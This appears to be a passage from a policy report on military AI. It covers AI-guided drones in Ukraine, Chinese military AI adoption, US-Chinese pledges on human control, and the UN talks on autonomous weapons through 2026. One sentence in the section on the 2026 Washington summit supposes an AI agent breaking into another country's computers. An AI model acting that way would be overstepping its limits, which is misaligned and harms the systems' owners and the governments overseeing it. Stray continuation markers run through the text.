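Neither army would give up armed drones during the war. A rule that a person must choose each target before software takes over is more realistic, and obeying it would be much less dangerous than obeying the submarine rules of 1936. A pilot who loses the link before choosing a target usually loses only a drone worth a few hundred dollars. But if jammers began to cut the link several kilometres from the target, before the pilot had seen anything to lock onto, units that complied would lose many attacks unless they could control their drones by cable.

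Breaches would be hard to prove. The Small Wars Journal article points out that a drone that attacks without a link may leave no video or operator's log. Each army collects the other's wreckage and can examine the software, a crude form of verification that needs neither government's consent. But one munition can have both human-authorised and AI-controlled modes, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, so finding the AI-controlled mode in a captured drone would not prove that anyone had used it.

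Russia and Ukraine have agreed to one limit on the use of drones and missiles, with poor results. In March 2025 they accepted a 30-day pause in attacks on energy facilities, and each soon accused the other of breaking it. Violations of a rule on target selection by software would be harder to verify than strikes on power stations, because the selection happens inside a computer, where outside observers can't see it.

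States could also set different rules for different targets. The Red Cross and many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports. Such a ban could still let machines choose to attack incoming drones, which have nobody on board. In Ukraine, an operator must currently still lock an interceptor onto a Russian attack drone before the interceptor flies the rest of the way alone, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Kokhanovskyy, who is now developing interceptors, would like to drop that step. Relaxing the requirement for interceptors would endanger few people, provided that the software did not mistake a manned aircraft for a drone.

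Autonomous attacks on people raise a further problem because soldiers sometimes try to surrender. Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, whose pilots watched their gestures and led them to Ukrainian lines. Drones like those Kokhanovskyy described would have killed them. But a ban on autonomous attacks on people would also apply to attacks on Russia's small infantry groups, which are among the targets Ukrainian commanders most want to hit.

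### Entrenchment without a shipyard

Ukraine's AI drones come from more than 200 companies, according to LB.ua, whereas large weapons programmes depend on a few suppliers and on equipment that lasts for decades. Brave1's shop offers 46 AI products. Many of the drones' parts, such as cameras, motors and small computers, also have civilian uses. Inspectors would have no equivalent of a missile plant to monitor. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that even criminals can buy or build some autonomous weapons. Vaynman and Volpe placed drones in their "dead zone" for arms control for similar reasons.

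The equipment itself would be easy to give up. An attack drone flies once, so a force that stopped buying guidance modules would use up its stock fairly quickly, and the National Guard's move to cables suggests that units can adapt. But a government could bring the modules back as easily. A new targeting mode may need only a software update, so rivals may not have the years they had to respond to a new battleship. Cheap parts make a limit easier to accept but also increase the risk that the other side will cheat.

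The larger obstacle to giving up drones is a shortage of soldiers. Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) describes a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines. Dagens' *A fix to manpower needs?* cites a CNN estimate that infantry make up at most 10% of most Ukrainian brigades, compared with a traditional 30%. At those rates, a brigade of 4,000 has at most 400 infantry instead of 1,200. If Ukraine gave up drones, each such brigade would need at least 800 more infantry, and Ukraine is already struggling to recruit. Requiring humans to choose targets would not create that shortage, though it might take more pilots than a force of self-directing drones would need.

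Ukraine's footage is also giving foreign companies a stake in the technology. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence firms may train AI models on the footage through a Ukrainian platform called Avengers Labs. The footage has to stay on the platform, but software trained on it to recognise vehicles can help a pilot lock on to a target or help a drone hunt for targets without a pilot. The firms would still have reason to sell such software after the war, whatever limits Ukraine had accepted for its own army.

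## AI in China's armed forces and US-Chinese talks on human control

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has written a great deal about how AI will change war, but it has not fought a large war since 1979 and publishes little about what its units actually use. China is the United States' main rival in AI, but the two governments have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, an American official said their presidents had applied a similar principle to other military decisions.

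### From networks to algorithms

Chinese planners divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives a force modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatization links them through networks. Intelligentization adds AI to interpret data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

Suppose a satellite photographs an American destroyer. In informatized warfare, the main task is to get the picture quickly to a missile unit, whose officers work out what it shows. In intelligentized warfare, software would compare the picture with radar and radio signals, identify the ship and recommend a weapon, and a commander would choose among the options. The force would still need a network to send data quickly, but it would expect to win by understanding the data sooner than its enemy.

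At the Communist Party's 2017 congress, Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the defence white paper of July 2019, said that war was becoming informatized and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the decisive change came in *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a text from China's National Defense University that treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict.

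Bresnick (2024) is more cautious in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noting that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps the definition vague. A university text shows what officers learn, but not that war plans depend on AI.

The PLA's leaders may also see AI that helps commanders decide as a remedy for weak officers. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Its leaders could therefore see a disadvantage in a rule that leaves more decisions to those officers. But the Party has always insisted on controlling the armed forces, and it may not want to hand decisions to software that it cannot discipline.

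### What the PLA buys and shows

Much of the public evidence on adoption comes from procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The Pentagon's spending limit for Maven alone is more than twice that total, but the Chinese figure leaves out classified contracts. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth.

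The suppliers that won the most contracts were state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters reported no state ownership. As with Ukraine's drones, a large group of firms with civilian customers would make compliance with any limit harder to check.

Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to support targeting, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and none was for a major weapon. The requests do not show which projects worked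 or whether any unit adopted the results.

Some of the requests were for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Recorded Future, a security company, judges in its study *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work and has very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models. For example, Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT.

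At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade proves that the PLA has at least a few of these machines, but not that their software works in combat. State media's examples of intelligentization at the parade included simulations for rehearsing it and AI to track the equipment.

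The Pentagon released its annual report on China's armed forces on 23 December 2025, but the published excerpts add little about the AI that the PLA has fielded. According to DefenseScoop (2025), officials wrote that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. Those models came from companies and universities, so the comparison describes what the PLA could use rather than what it has fielded.

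*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. But it found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions or make several machines fight together, and no evidence that units had done either.

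Outsiders know roughly how many Americans use Maven and what they do with it, but they have no comparable information about China. Secrecy could explain the difference. The main studies also end in December 2024 or July 2025, so they don't cover what the PLA has fielded since. The public evidence supports the claim that the PLA is experimenting widely with AI, but not that it already depends on it.

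### Chinese doubts

Bresnick read 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Several authors worried that commanders could not trust recommendations they could not explain, or might lose control of a system. Others thought nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. China also lacked combat data to train its models. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it.

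Wang and colleagues found similar worries in later military writing. PLA writers feared that models would invent facts or trap commanders in "information cocoons", where they saw only what the software selected. One article in the PLA's newspaper compared AI to a violin, because its results depend on the skill of the person using it.

Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes or make a war harder to contain, but Wang and colleagues found little research on escalation. The difference may reflect a change in what officers can publish, but the samples also differ. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find authors interested in escalation, and only 20 of his 59 articles came from authors known to be affiliated with the PLA. Wang and colleagues relied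 heavily on engineering journals. Fear of an AI-driven war is therefore well documented among Chinese experts, but less so among the officers who would use the systems.

### How each side cites the other

Each government justifies its programmes by pointing to the other's. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes how Chinese strategists studied the "Third Offset", an American plan to use robotics and autonomy to stay ahead of China and Russia. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to the PLA's advantage in numbers.

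In February 2025, when Google relaxed its restrictions on military uses of its AI, a PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". By then the PLA had been inviting Chinese companies to supply it with AI for at least two years. Pentagon officials wrote in their December 2025 report that China expects a revolution in warfare once armed forces "fully integrate" AI, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

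Each side also tends to think the other is doing better. On the Lawfare podcast, Bresnick said Americans worry about China catching up, while people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening. Officials who want money for AI can use these fears to argue for it.

Doctrine could make restraint harder. A force that plans to win by deciding faster than its enemy will be reluctant to accept a rule that slows its decisions, especially if it cannot check that the enemy has slowed down too. But the more each side fears the other's AI, the more it should gain from a limit that binds both.

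The record of US-Chinese talks suggests that rivalry is a bigger obstacle than doctrine. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, citing a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to the island. Neither decision followed any known change in the PLA's use of AI.

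Some Chinese strategists also hope to overtake the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a former director of the science and technology arm of China's Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A country with that hope would refuse a freeze that left it behind, much as the Soviet Union did in 1964. Neither refusal would require the country to have already built its forces around the weapon.

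### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary included the same point, as reported in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The first formal US-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva that May, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

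The Biden administration had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a person involved in every action critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

AI had probably not gone far into nuclear command by the time of the pledge. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had run Project Maven and then the Pentagon's first joint AI centre. In September 2019 he said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. His statement is good evidence of reluctance among the officers most likely to push for adoption, though he made it five years before the pledge and did not describe particular systems.

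By October 2024 the American position had moved a little. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, said that AI would help leaders by processing information faster but must never make the decision. Much less is known about China. One Chinese article in Bresnick's sample warned against using algorithms that people cannot explain in nuclear command or early warning, which suggests that such use was at least under discussion. No public evidence shows that either country had a system in which AI could order a launch.

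The pledge therefore required neither side to remove anything. It also allows the use of AI to shape the information a leader relies on when deciding. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a leader who wants to fire back before it lands may have only minutes to decide. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the sensors and forces to fire back in that time, which gives the PLA a reason to want faster warning.

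As a simplified example, suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. Warning software detects 99% of real attacks, but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as real ones, so any given alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. A president who took "99%" to mean that an attack was almost certain could start a nuclear war by mistake, even with the decision under human control.

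### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Donald Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments set up a dialogue that was to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. It said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the official Chinese statement still used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

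The dialogue was not specifically military. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers might be one trigger for a notification. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

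At the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Such a channel is useful only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the commitment in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation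 should be "launched without a human being involved".

The first version might forbid a drone from choosing its own target. Under the last, a commander could order an attack by a thousand drones and let each choose what to hit, because a person had launched the operation.

No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, said only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and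 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or check compliance.

| Meeting | Commitment | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries | AI in early warning and planning |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' statements | What counts as an incident |
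| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

### Why they agreed

Low integration of AI made the nuclear pledge easier, since neither side had given a machine the authority to launch. But AI was probably not yet used much in nuclear early warning by 2024 either, and the two governments did not agree to keep it out. Low integration also cannot explain the American position in Shenzhen, because US forces had by then used Maven in a war against Iran.

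A better explanation is that neither commitment requires either country to give up much. A ban on AI in early warning could deprive each country of a tool it may want, whereas leaders who already meant to keep the launch decision in human hands lose nothing by promising to do so. American officers approve Maven's strikes themselves, so they could satisfy most readings of Bessent's statement without changing how they work. Even the plans for an American command for autonomous warfare might be compatible with the loosest reading.

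China made the nuclear pledge two years after the three Western nuclear powers made theirs, even though the pledge required little of it. Beijing may have disliked following an American example, or it may have held the pledge back for a meeting at which both leaders wanted something to announce.

Both sides probably fear an accident. Chinese experts have written about uncontrollable escalation, and the incident channel would serve little purpose if neither government took the danger seriously. But a government acting mainly out of that fear would likely press for rules on warning systems, or at least for an agreed definition of a "major" operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war, which may partly explain why the fear has not yet led to more detailed rules.

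A rule on AI in early warning would better show how much the two governments are willing to give up. China may also find such a rule harder to accept later than now. If the PLA comes to rely on AI to warn of an attack in time to fire back, removing the AI would mean rebuilding the warning system or giving up the option of a quick response.

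## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

In November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons since 2014, when few armed forces had any AI in service. A few governments' positions hardened over those twelve years, as we would expect if adopting military AI makes governments less willing to accept limits. But the main opponents of a treaty were resisting one before they had much military AI, and some other governments became more willing to negotiate while their forces were buying more of it.

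### From a UN report to eleven principles

Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, raised the subject of autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that he worried machines might target civilians automatically. Heyns asked governments to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules, but the main military powers did not suspend theirs.

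Later that year CCW members agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member.

The experts agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. The principles state that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should also check that new weapons are lawful and protect them against hacking and theft. Even Russia could accept the principles, because they did not require any state to withdraw or redesign a weapon.

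The experts' instructions then became slightly more ambitious. In 2021 CCW members asked them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 their task became formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), so it could be a treaty or a voluntary declaration.

### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

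| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | American vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

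Support for the resolutions hardly changed over three years, even as AI-guided drones became common in Ukraine and each resolution asked for more than the last. The source for the wording of the 2025 resolution is Stop Killer Robots (2025), and the source for the 2026 result is Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

The American switch may have been a case of hardening, but it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which of several changes mattered. Between the votes of 2024 and 2025, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, the resolution moved towards negotiations, and American forces were using more AI. The Biden administration had not supported a treaty either, and voting for a report or consultations committed it to very little.

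Israel also moved from abstaining in 2023 to voting against in 2026. India voted against the first resolution but not the latest. The other opponents in 2026 were Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Belarus and North Korea probably voted that way more because they are Russia's allies than because of any AI of their own. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

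### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, had warned in March that technology would overtake states if they waited, according to bdnews24 (2026).

The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had long failed to settle. A draft published by the UN (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person has set the type of target in advance. Read literally, this wording includes many automatic guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles.

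The report attaches light duties to this broad description. It calls for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and human accountability. On the last day of the talks, Turkey said that the text set no new legal standards and did not require constant, direct human control, according to a UN transcript. The UN's transcript of the debate a week later, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Italy's delegate saying that people may exercise the judgment and control the report calls for directly or indirectly.

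Earlier drafts were stricter than the final version. Human Rights Watch found that the final text no longer required weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable, according to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. It also dropped references to ethics and to how companies design and develop the weapons. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The United States and Russia forced many of the cuts, including that of a rule that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

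Several of these requirements would have been hardest to meet for weapons that already use machine learning. Engineers often cannot explain why a model classified an object as a tank, and drone makers in Ukraine change their software too often for a lengthy legal review each time. The cuts therefore protected current practice, but they also preserved freedom to build future weapons, so they do not prove that the two governments were defending what they already had. The American delegate said that the group had simply needed more time to agree on when a modified weapon requires a new review.

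### What the Review Conference decided

By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. A year earlier, 42 states had joined a statement saying they were ready to do so, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

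Governments disagreed about how quickly to proceed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States suggested taking five years to produce a non-binding text.

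Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, in a dispute that had little to do with weapons. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Excélsior reported that Russia wanted to keep the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The conference never carried out its formal review of the existing protocols.

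Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes the changes to the proposed mandate in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During Friday night they accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and then gave up the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the draft mandate still told states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

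The members decided that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The experts may add other measures, and in 2028 they will recommend the instrument's legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, as Anews explains, but no state has committed to binding rules and any member can still block them.

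Russia obstructed the talks most. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, thought Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans had sought a compromise. Russia took most of the blame, but the compromise gave the United States much of what it wanted.

### Positions and weapons compared

The table sets six countries' positions beside examples of what their forces had in service or on display.

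| Country | | About 2014 | About 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Position | Too early to say where the talks should lead | Against a treaty | Against a treaty; offered a non-binding text |
| | Weapons | Automatic ship and missile defences | First Maven tools | Maven in every combatant command |
| Russia | Position | Some concern, but no call for a treaty | Against a treaty | Against negotiating one |
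| | Weapons | Automatic ship and air defences | New loitering munitions on display | Lancets in wide use; V2U reported |
| China | Position | Undecided | For a narrowly defined ban on use | For binding rules once conditions are ripe |
| | Weapons | Automatic ship guns; Israeli Harpy drones | Stealth attack drone on parade | Many uncrewed systems on parade; use unclear |
| Israel | Position | Against a ban | Against a treaty | Against a treaty |
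| | Weapons | Harpy drones; Iron Dome | The same, with newer loitering munitions | AI-assisted targeting, used in Gaza |
| India | Position | Worried about a technology gap | Too early for a treaty | For more discussion |
| | Weapons | Israeli loitering munitions | The same | Loitering munitions used against Pakistan in 2025 |
| France | Position | For discussion, not rules | For a political declaration | Willing to negotiate an instrument |
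| | Weapons | Automatic ship defences | The same | First loitering munitions |

Israel, China and India owned an autonomous weapon, the Harpy, before the talks began. Israel developed it around 1990. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto the radar without a further order.

The United States, Russia and Israel have never supported a treaty. In 2017 Russia argued that no such weapons existed. It has since dropped that argument, and in September 2026 it told CCW members that it already saw great advantages in them. Russia has used nearly opposite arguments to oppose a treaty, so neither is likely to be its real reason.

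France has moved toward accepting negotiations since 2017, when it and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration. By September 2026 it was willing to accept a mandate to negotiate, though it would have settled for less. Antena 3 lists European states among those that supported or would accept a protocol, but also names France, Germany and Britain as opponents of a binding law. France's own statement suggests that it was undecided on binding rules but was not blocking talks.

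India became slightly more flexible after using loitering munitions in combat. It no longer votes against the General Assembly's resolutions, but it wants the experts to keep deliberating and warns against stigmatising new technology.

In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off, that killed indiscriminately and that learned to exceed their instructions. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would have given up almost nothing. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by Excélsior, calls China's current position a calculated ambiguity.

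Military adoption of AI increased in all six countries while their positions moved in different directions, so adoption cannot be the main influence on whether they will negotiate. It may still have made some countries that already opposed negotiations more determined. The American case is consistent with this, and six countries are too few to rule it out.

### Promises without a treaty

In February 2023 the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia, China or India. The first version also included a commitment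 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, but the United States removed it before opening the declaration to other countries in November 2023.

The United States had announced the declaration at the first REAIM summit, a meeting on responsible military AI held in The Hague. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed that summit's call to action. A similar number supported the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its document. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

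None of these documents is legally binding, so fear of legal limits on weapons already in service does not explain the refusals in A Coruña well. Ukraine signed even though its army relies on AI more than most. The American refusal is consistent with a wider unwillingness to cooperate on military AI, but the Trump administration has also been sceptical of many international commitments unrelated to weapons.

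### How weapons in service set the standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that armed forces can also influence a treaty without opposing it, by shaping what people regard as normal. They hold that standards develop from how engineers design weapons and how crews use them, as well as from what diplomats say in public.

Navies began installing automatic guns around 1980 because a missile skimming the sea leaves a crew only seconds to respond. The operator turned the gun on, watched it and stopped it if something went wrong, but no longer aimed or fired it. Armed forces grew used to this arrangement over decades, with little public debate. When diplomats later asked how much human control was enough, many assumed that their forces' existing weapons had enough.

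In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators often lacked the time, technical understanding or knowledge of their surroundings to make a real decision. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an anti-radar missile. The crew were formally in control throughout, but they had about a minute to decide and trusted the computer. They shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen.

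If Bode and Huelss are right, entrenchment can weaken a treaty without preventing one. The language in Geneva has loosened as they would expect, but entrenchment may not be the reason. Campaigners began by demanding "meaningful human control", in 2025 the experts were discussing "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and in 2026 they settled on control and human judgment that may be indirect. The Pentagon's directive had used similarly vague wording since 2012, and governments that want freedom to build new weapons would have bargained for loose wording anyway. Stronger evidence would be that delegates rejected particular wording because an existing weapon would not meet it.

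Some governments have protected existing weapons more openly, through definitions and exemptions. Britain long defined an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no machine could do. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with other countries'. The American directive exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they defend bases or ships against sudden attacks and fire only at objects such as missiles.

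There is a good case for some exemptions. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Few important countries would join a treaty that banned these weapons, and a ban would put people aboard ships in greater danger. The Red Cross, which wants a strict treaty, would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to targets that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Incoming missiles are military by nature, so ships could keep the automatic guns that shoot them down.

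Long experience with automatic defensive guns also suggests practical rules. Crews normally turn the guns on only when they expect an attack. The guns fire only at objects within a certain range that move like a missile, and a sailor can stop them. Negotiators could turn these practices into limits on time, area and type of target, and a requirement that a person be able to stop the weapon. Such limits are less reliable for a drone that hunts soldiers in a town, where the people it detects may be civilians or may be trying to surrender.

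The wording of an exemption therefore matters. An exemption for defence against missiles would cover much of what armed forces have relied on for decades. If the exemption covered any weapon already in service, it would also include whatever they field before the treaty takes effect, which would give them a reason to field new weapons quickly.

### Why the talks have been slow

The consensus rule lets any member block a text, which could by itself cause much of the delay. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each had a 3% chance, it would be about 2%. In practice, diplomats weaken a text until the objections stop, as they did in November. But the rule does not explain why members object, and CCW members have adopted protocols by consensus before, on blinding lasers in 1995 and on unexploded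 munitions in 2003.

Definitions seem to have mattered less than the years of argument over them suggested. After the experts agreed on a description in September, the United States praised it as a major advance but still opposed negotiating binding rules.

Rivalry explains some of what happened at the conference better than any feature of the weapons. Russia spent the first day of a meeting on autonomous weapons disputing the European Union's right to speak. Also, neither Russia nor the United States could easily verify the other's compliance with a treaty.

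Beliefs about military value had already made agreement unlikely before most of the current weapons were in service. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to these weapons and predicted that states would not soon accept a ban or a widely ratified treaty, mainly because they were unsure how effective the weapons would be. He has been right so far. Such uncertainty is the opposite of an army's dependence on a weapon it knows well. The war in Ukraine has since reduced the uncertainty, but it has done so by showing that AI guidance is useful.

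There is less direct evidence for entrenchment. In the September debate the American, Russian and Israeli delegates discussed existing law, the time available and the proper forum, but none mentioned the cost of giving up equipment or retraining troops. They had little reason to mention it in public. The influence of entrenchment is easier to see in what the experts' text leaves out than in the refusal to negotiate, which began too early for entrenchment to have caused it.

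The timetable could make entrenchment a bigger obstacle. The Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare should be partly working by the time the experts report in 2028. The five-year process the United States proposed would have ended even later.

### Where a treaty could come from

Supporters of binding rules can use the next two years to write the strongest text they can in the CCW and press for a protocol in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged them to begin at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia or the United States could still refuse a protocol when the two years end.

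In September Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW. Under that article a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol, but adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus.

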